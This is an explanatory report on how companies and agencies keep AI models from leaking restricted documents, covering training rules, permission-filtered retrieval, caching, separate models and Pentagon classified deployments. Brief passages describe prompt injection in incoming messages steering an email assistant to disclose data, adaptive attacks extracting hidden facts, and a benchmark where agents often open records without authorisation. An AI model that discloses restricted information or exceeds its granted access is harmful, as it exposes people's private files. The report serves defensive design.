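Microsoft's early instructions follow the full-access rule closely. The person building the model selects files and names the security groups that may use it. The service leaves out any file those groups can't read and suggests other groups that would allow it to include more. Only members of the chosen groups can then use the model. In the example company, someone who selected all 17,000 documents and named the engineers would get a model trained on 15,000.

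In an accompanying Q&A, Microsoft sensibly advises customers to treat each model "as a copy of the trained data". A company wouldn't email 5,000 Project X files to its whole staff just because most of them would find nothing interesting there, and the same reasoning doesn't justify giving them all access to a model trained on those files.

Later documentation leaves more room for mistakes. Microsoft's overview of the 2026 version promises that tuned agents return only information the user may access, but says only that access controls "can be applied" during model training. Microsoft's administrator guide explains that the service records the files' permissions at training time, while the agent's owner can change who uses the agent at any time. The guide mentions no check that new users may read the training files. If there is no such check, an owner could share the Project X agent with all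 100 staff and undo the protection without changing the model. Permissions that change or were wrong from the start cause further problems.

The service has never been widely available. Microsoft required at least 5,000 Copilot licences, far more than the example company would need, and planned to extend access through its Frontier preview programme in April 2026. In June it announced a related product. According to Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026), this product trains models on a customer's own data and processes using reinforcement learning, which rewards good results.

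According to a notice to customers reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Copilot Tuning would pause by 20 August 2026 while Microsoft moved it to Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. Unfinished training runs would be lost, but existing tuned agents would keep working. Microsoft planned a public preview of the new version for September and general release from December 2026. The notice does not explain how the new version will decide which files a model may train on, so a customer would need to check whether the full-access rule still applies.

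### When permitted documents reveal a restricted fact

The full-access rule and non-interference both protect documents, but a secret can sometimes be pieced together from documents that everyone may read. Suppose only the Project X files mention the planned factory closure. The general documents include a new bus timetable that drops the factory stop from July, a canteen supplier's contract that ends in June, and a training calendar that lists no courses at the factory in the autumn. A model trained only on the general documents could combine these details and advise a technician not to apply for a transfer to the factory.

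The answer breaks neither rule. Deleting every Project X file would leave it unchanged, as non-interference requires, and the technician could have reached the same conclusion by reading the timetable, the contract and the calendar. But hardly anyone reads 10,000 documents with that question in mind, whereas searching them with a model takes almost no effort. The company may have been relying on the difficulty of the search without realising it.

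Governments call this problem classification by compilation. Under Executive Order 13526 (2009), US officials can classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal a further connection that qualifies for classification. An office file system has no equivalent, because each access list belongs to one document and each link in the graph joins one reader to one document. They can't be used to set a rule that a person may read any two of three files but not all three.

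The company could restrict one of the revealing documents, but staff need the bus timetable, and another file may give the same hint. It would be more practical to question the general model about the company's most sensitive plans before opening it to everyone. Only people who already know the plans can judge the answers, so the executives would have to take part. Searching the documents instead of training on them would not solve the problem, since a model can also combine passages that it looks up.

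### Is the rule too strict?

Under the full-access rule, a user who is barred from one training document is barred from the model, just as if they were barred from 5,000. An engineer who is allowed to read all but one of the Project X model's 15,000 training documents may not use the model at all, even though that one document may have barely affected its parameters.

When only a few documents cause the conflict, the company can resolve it by leaving them out of training. This removes one file in 15,000 from the training data and lets the engineer use the model. The word "almost" still needs some caution, because many phone numbers that appeared only once leaked in the Enron experiment.

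The objection is much stronger when access lists are nearly identical. If managers withheld each of the 5,000 Project X files from exactly one of the 20 engineers, and 250 files from each engineer, every engineer could still read 95% of the project. Yet under the strict rule, a model for all 20 could not include any of the files, because each is withheld from someone. A model for ten of the engineers could include 2,500.

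Tiwari and colleagues suggest a looser definition for such cases, ε-non-interference, which allows restricted documents to affect an answer slightly. For any set of possible answers O, let p be the probability that the answer falls in O after training on one version of the documents, and p′ the probability after training on another version that differs only in buckets the asker may not read. The requirement is:

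e^(−ε) ≤ p / p′ ≤ e^ε

When ε is zero, the two probabilities must be equal, which is ordinary non-interference. When ε is 0.1, they can differ by a factor of about 1.1. If a model trained without Voss's file would advise against assigning him to a night shift 20% of the time, adding the file could raise that to about 22% at most. An engineer would learn very little from one answer.

The definition resembles differential privacy, but that method normally protects one record at a time. Protecting 2,000 personnel files together multiplies ε by 2,000, so even a very strict value of 0.01 per file becomes 20 for the bucket. At that value, the bucket could change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million. Differential privacy also limits what the model learns from the files, even when the users are personnel staff who may read them. Tiwari and colleagues cite studies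 in which fine-tuning GPT-2 with differential privacy at an ε of 8 reduced its accuracy by between 1% and 40%, and those studies protected only single examples.

ε-non-interference avoids the multiplication by comparing whole buckets from the start, and it lets people with permission benefit fully from their own files. But Tiwari and colleagues left the design of a system that achieves it to future work. Repeated questions would also use up the protection. If each answer has an ε of 0.1, the only general guarantee for 100 answers together is an ε of 10, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000. An engineer who asks ten questions a day would get there in two working weeks.

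The company can check that the strict rule is met without estimating how much the model has memorised. Where the lists are as tangled as in the 20-engineer example, it may be better to keep the files out of training and let the model look them up when someone with permission to read them asks.

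## Permission-based retrieval: keeping restricted documents out of training

With permission-based retrieval, the company leaves its 7,000 restricted files out of training. When someone asks a question, it gives the model only passages that person is allowed to read, so the existing access control lists still apply. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, normally works this way. Microsoft tells customers that Copilot follows their existing permissions and that their data is not used to train its foundation models.

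### One question from start to finish

An engineer asks the company's assistant who could cover the night shift during the Project X trial in May.

Before the question was asked, a program split the 17,000 documents into about 68,000 passages of roughly 250 words each. An embedding model then converted each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. A vector database stores the vectors with an index that makes them quick to search.

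Each passage also needs a copy of its document's permissions. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes copying permissions from SharePoint, the company's document-sharing system, into the search index when a document is added. The index then stores the fixed ID numbers of the users and groups who may read each file.

When the question arrives, the assistant identifies the engineer and the engineer's groups from the company login. It can't rely on anything typed into the chat, where anyone could claim to be an executive. The system converts the question into a vector and looks for the closest passages. Daniel Voss's warning letter is a good match because it concerns a night-shift technician's absences. The May rota, which all staff may read, and the trial plan from the Project X files are also good matches.

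Similarity alone doesn't show that the letter is off limits. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) explains that vector databases are good at finding similar text, but deciding who may see it is a separate task. A permission filter therefore compares the engineer's groups with the IDs stored beside each passage, then removes the letter and keeps the rota and the plan.

The system puts those two passages into the prompt with the question and an instruction to cite them. The model names two technicians and links to both documents. If the engineer opens either one, the file system checks their permissions again. A log records the account, the time, the question and the passages the model received.

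Nothing from Voss's letter reached the model. If the letter had been a commendation, the model would have received the same two passages, as long as the letter did not affect the search itself. Non-interference therefore depends on where in the search the filter operates.

### Filtering before or after the search

The company can search the whole collection for the best matches, then have a program remove those the asker may not read. This is the most common approach, according to OpenFGA, an open-source permission-checking system. Alternatively, the company can search only the passages the asker may read. Either way, only permitted passages should reach the model, but the two methods differ in search quality, speed and security.

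Filtering afterwards can leave too little. If seven of the ten best matches come from restricted files, the model receives three passages, even though there may be useful permitted ones in eleventh place and below. The program can compensate by collecting more candidates. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, measure how many more with an inflation factor, λ:

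λ = items in the index / items in the index that the asker may read (rounded up)

They then estimate the time a search takes as:

cost = a × log(n) + b × λ × e + c

Here n is the number of items in the index, e is the number of candidates the search would normally keep, and a, b and c are constants measured on the computer in use. An engineer is allowed to read 60,000 of the company's 68,000 passages, so λ is 2 after rounding up. For someone allowed to read 1% of a large archive, λ is 100, and the search has to keep 100 times as many candidates.

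Han and colleagues tested several arrangements on a million image descriptions with artificial permissions for 82 roles, the narrowest of which covered only about 42 items. Their own methods, Veda and EffVeda, group items by who may read them and duplicate a few groups where that saves the most time. HoneyBee, an earlier method, also splits the collection by role.

| Arrangement | Searches per second | Storage compared with one index |
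|---|---|---|
| One shared index, filtered afterwards | 24 | 1.0 |
| HoneyBee | 163 | about 1.1 |
| EffVeda | 1,913 | about 1.1 |
| Veda | 2,024 | about 1.1 |
| A separate index for each role | 5,766 | 11.4 |

Filtering afterwards also made the results worse when a question's closest matches lay outside the asker's own documents, as when an engineer asks about night-shift absences. In those cases, the shared index returned 90–93% of the items it should have found, while Veda and the separate indexes returned at least 99%. ACORN-1, which applies the filter while searching a shared index, handled 2,118 searches a second but found fewer than 40% of the right items.

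*HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) had reported similar trade-offs a year earlier. Its method made searches up to six times faster than filtering the results afterwards, but used 1.4 times the storage. In the paper's tests, a separate index for each role took 27 times the storage of a shared one.

These differences shrink when people may read most of the collection. Han and colleagues search the shared index and filter the results afterwards whenever the asker may read more than 80% of the items. The company's engineers may read 88%, so their searches would be handled this way. A computer can compare a question with all 68,000 passages in a fraction of a second, so the company can choose on security grounds. One index per bucket would need no duplicates, whereas one per access policy would store the general documents four times and take up just over three times the space.

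Filtering first is more secure than filtering afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates filtering afterwards as "insufficient alone", because the database has already returned the restricted passage and only one filter keeps it from the model. Its worked example, an insurance claims office, filters during the search, checks the results again afterwards and keeps the most sensitive class of documents in a separate index. In *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), simulated bugs in application code caused leaks in two of 1,000 searches, while filtering inside the database caused none. This difference is small, and the leak rate depends on which bugs the simulation included.

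Restricted files can also affect the order of the results, so *Privacy Conductor* (2026) recommends deciding permission before ranking. Many keyword searches give more weight to words that are rare across the collection. If "closure" appears in hundreds of Project X files, it counts for less in everyone's searches, even those of staff who may not read the files. Espiritu and Cash (2026) showed in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* that side effects of filtering results after a search can reveal the contents of hidden records in widely used databases. Separate indexes with separate word counts avoid the problem.

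Letting the model read everything and then filtering its finished answer gives much weaker protection. In *Contextual Candour* (2026), Qwen 2.5 14B had a leak rate of 46.5% when given documents of mixed sensitivity and a policy on what to disclose. The rate fell to 33.8% when the model checked its own answers, and to 10.4% when the stronger GPT-5.1 checked them. Using a language model to decide who may read what is also too unreliable. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85% accuracy for such a filter, whereas comparing ID numbers avoids errors of judgement.

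Blocking copied text doesn't stop a model from revealing restricted facts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, added a guard that stopped a model from copying any run of 20 tokens from its documents. An attacker who adapted each question to the previous answer still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts in three questions. Their survey of 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems also favours permission checks. Adaptive attackers recovered protected information in 38% of the studies that measured copied text, but in 4% of those that measured blocked access. Few of the studies tried such attackers, so the 4% figure is probably too low.

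### Checking the system and withdrawing access

Permission-based retrieval is the easiest option to audit because the company can test the filter exhaustively, which nobody can do with a trained model. With 100 staff and 17,000 documents, there are 1.7 million pairs of a person and a document. A program can compare the filter's decision with the file system's for every pair. The filter should allow 1,141,000 pairs, the number of links in the company's permission graph, and refuse the rest. *Privacy Conductor* evaluates its own permission component the same way.

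Commercial services have begun to offer tools for smaller checks. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes two in *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base adds APIs and console support* (2026). They help administrators audit the permissions stored for documents and find out why a user doesn't see an expected file.

When someone complains, an auditor can use the retrieval log to look up which passages the model received and check whether the asker was allowed to read them, without relying on the uncertain estimates that attribution methods produce for trained models. The log doesn't show which passages the model used, and the model's citations may be wrong. Both limits matter for accuracy, but they don't affect access control if the asker was allowed to read every passage in the prompt. The log needs its own access control list, because a record of who asked about a factory closure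 may be as sensitive as the files about it.

Withdrawing access is also simple. When an engineer leaves Project X, an administrator removes them from the group, and later searches omit the project's files without any change to the model. To withdraw a document, the company deletes its passages from the index. Han and colleagues handle a changed permission by moving the item between groups, so only the affected indexes need updating.

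According to Liu and colleagues, entries marked as deleted can remain in a common type of index until the operator rebuilds it, and someone with access to the stored vectors may be able to recover part of the text. Rebuilding an index is much faster than retraining a model. EffVeda took between 36 and 95 seconds to build its indexes for a million items.

### When the permissions were already too loose

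Even a perfect filter reproduces any mistakes in the access lists. In November 2024, Business Insider reported that some companies that installed Microsoft Copilot found it let ordinary employees read sensitive personnel documents and executives' email. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents*, which summarised the report, some IT departments had chosen "allow all" for their personnel software because it was easier than selecting individual users.

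Employees had always had permission to open the files, so Copilot had not bypassed any restrictions, but it made the files much easier to find. Someone looking for the chief executive's email once had to know where it was stored, but a search by meaning can find it from a vague question. The company would have the same problem if a manager had saved Voss's letter in a folder open to all staff. The night-shift answer could then mention his warning and cite the letter correctly, and the log would show that the engineer had permission to read it.

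The usual remedy is to correct the permissions before introducing the assistant. Microsoft's *Governance in the age of AI* advises companies to have employees regularly confirm that shared sites are still needed and properly managed, to restrict highly confidential items to people who need them, and to search for overshared files. It also recommends links that anyone in the company can open, at least as a secondary option, so that staff don't add large groups to a file just to share it. Such links are a poor default for sensitive files such as personnel records, though they may be sensible for routine documents.

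ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that a later Copilot fault came instead from a coding error. The error let Copilot Chat use draft and sent emails with confidentiality labels, although company policies excluded them. Microsoft said that nobody saw anything they weren't already authorised to see. The fault is still a warning for companies that rely on labels as an extra layer of control, because checking the ordinary permissions, which remained correct, would not have revealed it.

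### Out-of-date permissions and shared caches

The index uses a copy of each document's permissions, and that copy can go out of date. Microsoft explains that Azure AI Search, its search service for such systems, filters some types of storage using permission data that a synchronisation process writes into the index. If an administrator removes an engineer from a file's access list at 9 a.m. and the next synchronisation runs at midnight, the assistant can keep giving the engineer passages from that file until then.

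Copied permissions can also be incomplete. Azure AI Search supports up to 1,000 permission entries per SharePoint file, and Microsoft warns that permissions beyond that limit may not take effect when a user runs a query.

A second, live check reduces the delay. One AWS product first filters the search using the stored permissions, then checks with SharePoint whether the user may still read each document it found. AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement* lists several other document systems that allow live checks, including Google Drive and Box, but Amazon's own S3 storage does not allow them. The live check can only remove documents, so if an administrator gives someone access to a file after the last synchronisation, the first filter will still exclude it and the person may have to wait for the next synchronisation. This delay is safer than showing a document to someone who has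 lost access to it.

The system also needs a safe response when it can't check permissions. AWS returns no documents in that case. Getting no answer will annoy people, but falling back to unfiltered results could expose the whole collection during a brief failure of the login system.

Caching can expose restricted information in a less obvious way. To save time and money, an assistant may store its answers to common questions and reuse them. Suppose an executive asks how many staff Project X will need, and the assistant combines the engineers' plans with the personnel files. If it stores the answer under the wording of the question alone, the next employee to ask the same question gets the executive's answer, because the assistant doesn't run a new search or the permission filter that goes with it.

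The assistant should instead store each answer under both the question and the asker's access policy. The company has only four access policies, so the assistant would need to save at most four answers to each question. It should also discard saved answers when the underlying documents or their permissions change.

Some systems also cache permission decisions, because asking a separate permission service about every document is slow. *ARACDE* (2026) describes a design for databases in which any policy change clears the cached decisions in every connected database. If one database doesn't confirm, the system cancels the change. This keeps the databases consistent, but an administrator's attempt to withdraw someone's access could fail because one database is offline, so the administrator needs a clear warning.

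### Answers that reach several people

The full-access rule covers everyone who will see an answer, and Bhatt and colleagues apply the same condition to each retrieved passage. In their example, Alice asks an email assistant to draft a reply to Bob. The assistant may use only passages that both Alice and Bob may read, whereas an ordinary retrieval system would search everything Alice may read. If Charlie receives a copy, he must have permission too. In a shared document, the rule covers everyone who can open it.

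Let V be the set of people who will see the text, and A(m) the set of people who may read passage m. The system may use the passage only if:

V ⊆ A(m)

In words, every person in V must also be in A(m). For a report written by an engineer and a member of the personnel staff, the assistant may use only the 10,000 general documents. Adding readers can only shrink this set.

The rule is most restrictive when Bob works for another company. An outsider is on none of the access lists, so the assistant may not use even a harmless document like the canteen menu. It would have to answer a supplier's question about delivery times using only the supplier's email and the model's general knowledge.

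Bhatt and colleagues therefore allow an exception if Alice reviews drafts before they go out. The system can then ask for her explicit consent to use a passage that Bob isn't allowed to read. If the assistant sends messages on its own, it must leave the passage out. Alice can't rely on checking only the finished draft, because instructions hidden in an incoming message can make the assistant disclose information in a form she doesn't notice. But someone who sees ten consent requests for every email will soon approve them without reading them. The company could reduce the number of requests by keeping a bucket of delivery terms, price lists and similar documents that it has already approved for outsiders.

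Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, tested the same kind of rule on an assistant that remembers conversations with different groups of people. In 10,000 artificial conversation histories, 82% of the prompts built without a permission check contained something that at least one person present was not entitled to see. With the check, none of 200,000 prompts did. This is expected because the design excludes such items before the model runs. The result depends on the system correctly identifying everyone present, and when it can't, it uses only public items.

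With the check, the assistant was no worse at finding permitted information than with other filters that enforced the same policy. The share of relevant permitted items that appeared in the top five results was 30 percentage points higher than with an unfiltered search, because facts about other people no longer took up places.

Liu also limits access to saved summaries that combine several sources. If the assistant can't separate the sources, only people allowed to see all of them may see the summary. In the company, a saved summary of a personnel file and a Project X plan would be available only to the three executives. Without such a rule, a summary could put restricted facts into an index without an access list.

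The participant check can't stop a model from piecing together a secret from permitted passages. To address this, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends adding a filter for particular people, places or other details. Such a filter might catch the factory's name but would be less likely to catch the bus timetable.

### Does retrieval supply enough?

Bhatt and colleagues describe retrieval as a complement to fine-tuning, not a replacement. They write that fine-tuning "has been shown to more effectively embed domain knowledge into a model", citing a 2024 case study on agriculture. They add that a fine-tuned model needs less text in each prompt, which makes it cheaper to run. The evidence is already dated, because the models available for a 2024 study are now several generations old.

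The argument looks weakest for specific facts. In the *In-Cell Learning* experiment, keyword search almost always found them when the index was clean. Retrieval also handles updates better. If the Project X budget was revised yesterday, the assistant can quote the new figure and link to the document as soon as the index updates. A fine-tuned model would need more training and might still produce the old figure. The saving from shorter prompts must be weighed against the cost of repeated training.

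The case for training is stronger when an answer depends on several documents. In the same experiment, retrieval alone did worse on such questions than training and retrieval together, although the comparison used short, artificial facts.

Longer prompts should narrow the gap. Several current models accept about a million tokens at once, or roughly 750 of the company's thousand-word documents. That is only 4% of the collection, but the 40 sets of meeting notes that explain Project X's delay would fit easily. Finding all 40 is harder. A model that works as an agent can search repeatedly, using a name from one set of notes to find the next. Comparisons from 2024 that used a single search are therefore a poor guide to what retrieval can do now, though an agent can still miss a document that uses unfamiliar terms.

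Repeated searching creates no new access problem if every search runs with the user's permissions, but it does if the agent has its own account with broad access and must judge what the user may see. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests how well agents recognise that they need authorisation before opening a record. On 12 tasks with an ordinary, unmodified request, the pass rate was 86.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest current models, and 30.6% for Doubao-Seed. Even 86.1% is far too low for access to personnel files, so the search service must enforce the permissions.

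Questions about patterns across thousands of files are harder for both methods, and training has less of an advantage on them than it first appears. If a personnel manager asks what share of warning letters concern absence, ten retrieved letters can't give a reliable answer. A fine-tuned model may reflect the pattern in the letters it writes, but Huang and colleagues found that its direct answer can be quite inaccurate. An agent that counts the letters across all 2,000 personnel files is slower, but the manager can check its work.

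The case for training is still strongest for style and terminology. Retrieving a few letters and a glossary of abbreviations may be enough for occasional use, but it works less well for a department that drafts hundreds of documents a week and wants the model to follow many small, unwritten conventions.

But much of that style is probably in the 10,000 general documents. The company can fine-tune one model on those, open it to all 100 staff under the full-access rule, and use permission-based retrieval for everything else. It would then have a reason to train on restricted files only if it wanted the model to learn habits found nowhere else, such as how the personnel department words a final warning.

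## Separate models and separate systems

A company that still wants to train on restricted files can train several models instead of one. Each model trains only on documents that all of its users may read, so each satisfies the full-access rule. The example company would need four models, one each for most staff, the personnel staff, the engineers and the executives. The engineers' model never trains on Daniel Voss's warning letter, so no question can make it reveal the letter.

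The arrangement also satisfies non-interference if each person always reaches the right model and nothing passes between the models. How safe these assumptions are depends on what the models share.

### Three degrees of separation

The cheapest setup runs all four models on the same computers. Staff log in to one service, and a program looks up each person's access policy and passes their question to the matching model. A fault in that program could send an engineer's question to the executives' model, and a shared cache could return an answer meant for someone else. Whoever runs the machines can usually read every log and copy any model.

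Separate deployments avoid some of this by giving each group its own service, with its own login, cache and logs. If an engineer's question goes to the personnel service by mistake, the service rejects it because the engineer has no account there. Sandia National Laboratories, one of three US nuclear weapons laboratories, built a private version of ChatGPT behind a firewall. According to the Albuquerque Journal, an early version took less than 27 days to build, and six months of testing followed. The firewall keeps outsiders away from the data but doesn't separate Sandia's teams from one another, which would require a deployment for each access policy.

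The strictest version uses separate networks run by separate staff. The US military labels its networks by impact level. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that level 6 handles information up to secret, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. In *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, Constantin (2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave plans to run its platform in sealed rooms, while the contractor Leidos handles accreditation and cyber operations. The people who maintain a system can often read what is on it, so they need clearance too. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI promises engineers and safety researchers with security clearances for its classified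 work.

The table shows which leaks each arrangement prevents.

| Possible leak | Copies on shared machines | Separate deployments | Separate networks and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reveals another group's training documents to its users | yes | yes | yes |
| Software passes a question to the wrong model | no | yes | yes |
| A cache or log exposes another group's answers | no | yes | yes |
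| An administrator reads another group's material | no | no | yes |
| Someone who belongs to two groups copies text across | no | no | no, but it is harder |

The first row holds only if the company chose the training documents correctly. If someone puts Voss's letter into the engineers' training set by mistake, a separate network will not help.

A network closed to outsiders can also have many users. The Albuquerque Journal reported that Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, would move its Venado supercomputer, with OpenAI models installed, to a classified network. Up to 15,000 scientists were to have access to the models. If the laboratory trained one of the models on restricted documents, the full-access rule would require every user to have permission to read all of those documents.

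### How many models?

A person either may or may not read each restricted bucket, so every additional bucket doubles the number of possible access policies. With m restricted buckets:

possible access policies = 2ᵐ

The example company has two restricted buckets and four possible policies. Five buckets would give 32 policies, and 20 would give 1,048,576.

Only policies that someone holds need a model, so a company with 100 staff needs at most 100 models, however many buckets it has. That is still a lot of models, and some would serve a single person. A software firm can quickly approach this limit if every code repository has its own permissions and each programmer works on a different handful of repositories.

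The company can reduce the number of models by letting people use models trained on less than they may read, which the full-access rule allows. It could train one model on the general documents alone and one for each restricted bucket, using that bucket plus the general documents. That makes m + 1 models, or three for the example company and 21 for a company with 20 restricted buckets. The executives could use any of the three, but none would be trained on both the personnel files and Project X.

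The number of models also affects maintenance. Revising a personnel file makes two of the company's four models out of date, and revising a general document makes all four out of date. If a company with 20 restricted buckets had a model for every possible policy, revising a document in one of those buckets would make 524,288 models out of date.

### Clearance levels and compartments

Ordered clearance levels need far fewer models. DW lists the US government's three main levels of classified information as confidential, secret and top secret. Someone cleared for secret material may also read confidential material, so nobody has access to, for example, confidential and top secret material but not secret material. Each level's model can train on everything at or below that level.

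With L levels above unclassified, an organisation therefore needs L + 1 models instead of 2ᴸ. Three levels need four models instead of eight, and 20 levels would need only 21.

But agencies also divide secrets into compartments, like the categories in the Bell-LaPadula model, and people may read only the compartments they need for their work. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), the former CIA analyst Brian Raymond gives the example of an analyst working on Iraq, who has no reason to read covert agents' reports on Chinese military technology.

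Compartments behave like the company's restricted buckets, and they bring the doubling back. Suppose an agency has three classified levels and c compartments, all at the top level. It needs three models for unclassified, confidential and secret material, and up to 2ᶜ for top secret:

models needed = 3 + 2ᶜ, at most

Five compartments could require 35 models, and 20 could require 1,048,579, so ordered levels barely reduce the number of models needed. *DOMBA* (2024) stores a separate version of its models for each access level, and its experiments exclude people who have several access rights.

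### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified documents

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the US Defense Department was discussing whether to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified documents. Until then, according to The Decoder, models could read classified material but not be trained on it.

Under the plan, companies would train copies of their models in a data centre approved for classified projects. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that company staff would see classified information only rarely, and only with the right clearance. Such models might give more detailed answers about situations that resemble past events unknown to the public. The Pentagon intended to first test how well models performed with unclassified data.

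These precautions separate the military's models from the public ones, but they don't determine who within the military may use each model. Aalok Mehta, who led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that one model shared by departments with different clearances could reveal information to people who should not have it. He thought it would be easier to keep the information off the internet than to prevent this.

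For example, a model trained on reports that name an informant might reveal the name to an officer who asks about supply routes in the same district. Under the full-access rule, only people allowed into every compartment could use a model trained on every secret report, and there are probably very few of them. To give everyone else a trained model, the Pentagon would have to divide the training by compartment as well as by network.

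It is unclear whether the training has begun. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a May 2026 press release from the War Department (the administration's new name for the Defense Department), announces that eight companies will deploy their technology on level 6 and level 7 networks, but does not mention training. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a letter to the defence secretary that the department had given virtually no details of these contracts. None of the ten numbered questions in the letter (Warren 2026) is about training on classified documents.

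A lawsuit by The Intercept later produced more than 400 pages of papers from the department's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, many of them heavily redacted, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). With so little published, the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the training has not started. More is known about unclassified work. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the military version of ChatGPT keeps data within its own environment and does not use it to train models.

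### What agencies use instead

Defence and intelligence agencies use permission-based retrieval. Raymond now runs Unstructured, which converts clients' files, including unusual classified formats for the government, into searchable text. Ask Sage sells an interface that lets staff question commercial models and get answers based on their own restricted documents. By April 2026, 14,000 teams in 27 government agencies subscribed to it. Arize AI tests these systems for errors.

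German gives the example of an analyst on the Iraq desk who asks such a system to count US warships in the Persian Gulf. The system searches only a private library of documents for the analyst's tasks, and a commercial model on secure servers writes the answer. If the analyst asked about agents in China, the system would find nothing, because the library has no documents on China and the model was never trained on any.

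The agency avoids training a large number of models by restricting access to the document libraries and letting everyone share one model, which contains no secrets. Twenty compartments need 20 libraries. Someone cleared for three compartments can search all three libraries and get an answer that combines their contents, without the agency building anything new.

Many of these systems erase questions and answers when a session ends. That protects secrets, but an auditor will still need the retrieval log, so the agency should keep it separately.

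In April, the Pentagon's own platform, GenAI.mil, handled only unclassified work and could not search databases of secret files. Agencies that wanted answers from classified documents still needed products such as Ask Sage.

Raymond thinks that if every analyst's assistant had trained on an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". He has a commercial interest in the argument because he sells an alternative to that kind of training, but the full-access rule leads to the same conclusion. Retrieval also has limits. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, calls the problem a catch-22, because a model with too little information can't do its job.

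### What separate models cost

Training costs rise because the models overlap. If the example company trains each of its four models from the same base model, one pass over the data processes 54,000 documents:

10,000 + 12,000 + 15,000 + 17,000 = 54,000

A single shared model would process 17,000. The company can save much of the difference by training the general model first, then copying it three times and training each copy on the restricted files its users may read. The total falls to 24,000:

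10,000 + 2,000 + 5,000 + 7,000 = 24,000

The copies may lose some of what they learned from the general documents while they train on new ones, so the company would probably have to mix some of the old material back in.

The models also take up space. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) puts the size of one copy of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, at about 130 gigabytes. Four copies would take about 520 gigabytes, and 100 would take about 13,000. A copy has to be in a computer's fast memory to answer promptly, so the executives' model would occupy expensive hardware to serve three people.

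Separate models can share hardware more easily than testing. The company must check each model separately, and under the full-access rule testers may see answers only from models they are allowed to use. The engineers can test the Project X model, but only the three executives can test their own. The executives would have to write the questions and read the answers themselves, or leave the model largely untested.

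When a better base model appears, the company must train and test all four models again before everyone can benefit, and separate networks add an approval process. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that approval of an AI system for the Pentagon's classified networks once took 18 months or more, and that people in the industry now say it takes less than three. Even three months is a noticeable delay because the technology changes quickly.

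Early in 2026 the Pentagon decided at short notice to replace Anthropic's models on its classified networks, after the two fell out over limits on military use of the models. In March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin moving operations in Iran to other models (*Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). By September about 90% of the classified work had moved, according to a senior official in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). As far as is known, Anthropic's models had not been trained on classified documents. If they had, the Pentagon would also have had to repeat that training with the new vendors' models.

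Delays affect unclassified systems too. OpenAI expected its model to reach GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*), but it arrived on 31 August after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

One US official told Vincent that work that takes 20 minutes with a commercial assistant at home would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as access to email and the ability to build agents. This is one person's estimate, and the complaint about agents fits poorly with the War Department's statement that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of them on the platform. But it suggests that an isolated system can fall behind in the tools around the model as well as the model itself.

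Separate models also make it harder to answer questions that cross compartments. Suppose the company skips the executives' model to save money, and an executive asks how many more staff Project X will need. The executive may be able to get the planned number of posts from the Project X model and find out who is available from the personnel model, but has to put the two answers together.

Pasting one model's answer into the other creates a new leak. If the executive copies a list of technicians with final warnings into the Project X service, that service's log will contain personnel information that the engineers who maintain the log could read. A fourth model trained on both buckets would solve the problem but add to the costs above.

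### Sharing a model without sharing the documents

Another drawback of separate models is that each learns from less material. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the three nuclear weapons laboratories of the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), have tried to avoid this. Each has documents that it can't easily give to the others. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes how they used federated learning to train a joint prototype called Chandler.

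Each laboratory starts with the same model and trains it on its own documents. The laboratories then exchange the resulting parameters, and a program averages them. If θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the three sets of parameters, the simplest version is:

θ(shared) = (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃) / 3

Each laboratory receives the averaged model and trains it again. The documents never leave the site.

Carlson tested the method on two billion tokens of public research papers, split three ways. Sandia's share was 709 million tokens, about 35%. Training an eight-billion-parameter model took 45 hours on the pooled papers, 28 hours with the federated method and 15 hours on Sandia's share alone. The federated method was faster than pooling because the laboratories worked at the same time. Carlson gives no quality scores for the three versions, so the results don't show how much quality a laboratory loses by training alone.

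The method keeps the documents separate, but the averaged parameters reflect all three collections, so a Sandia employee who uses Chandler could receive information from a Los Alamos document. The full-access rule therefore applies as it would if the laboratories had put their files on one disk. The computer that does the averaging also receives each laboratory's own parameters, along with the version from before that round. Jun and No found that membership inference works much better when a tester can compare a model with its earlier version.

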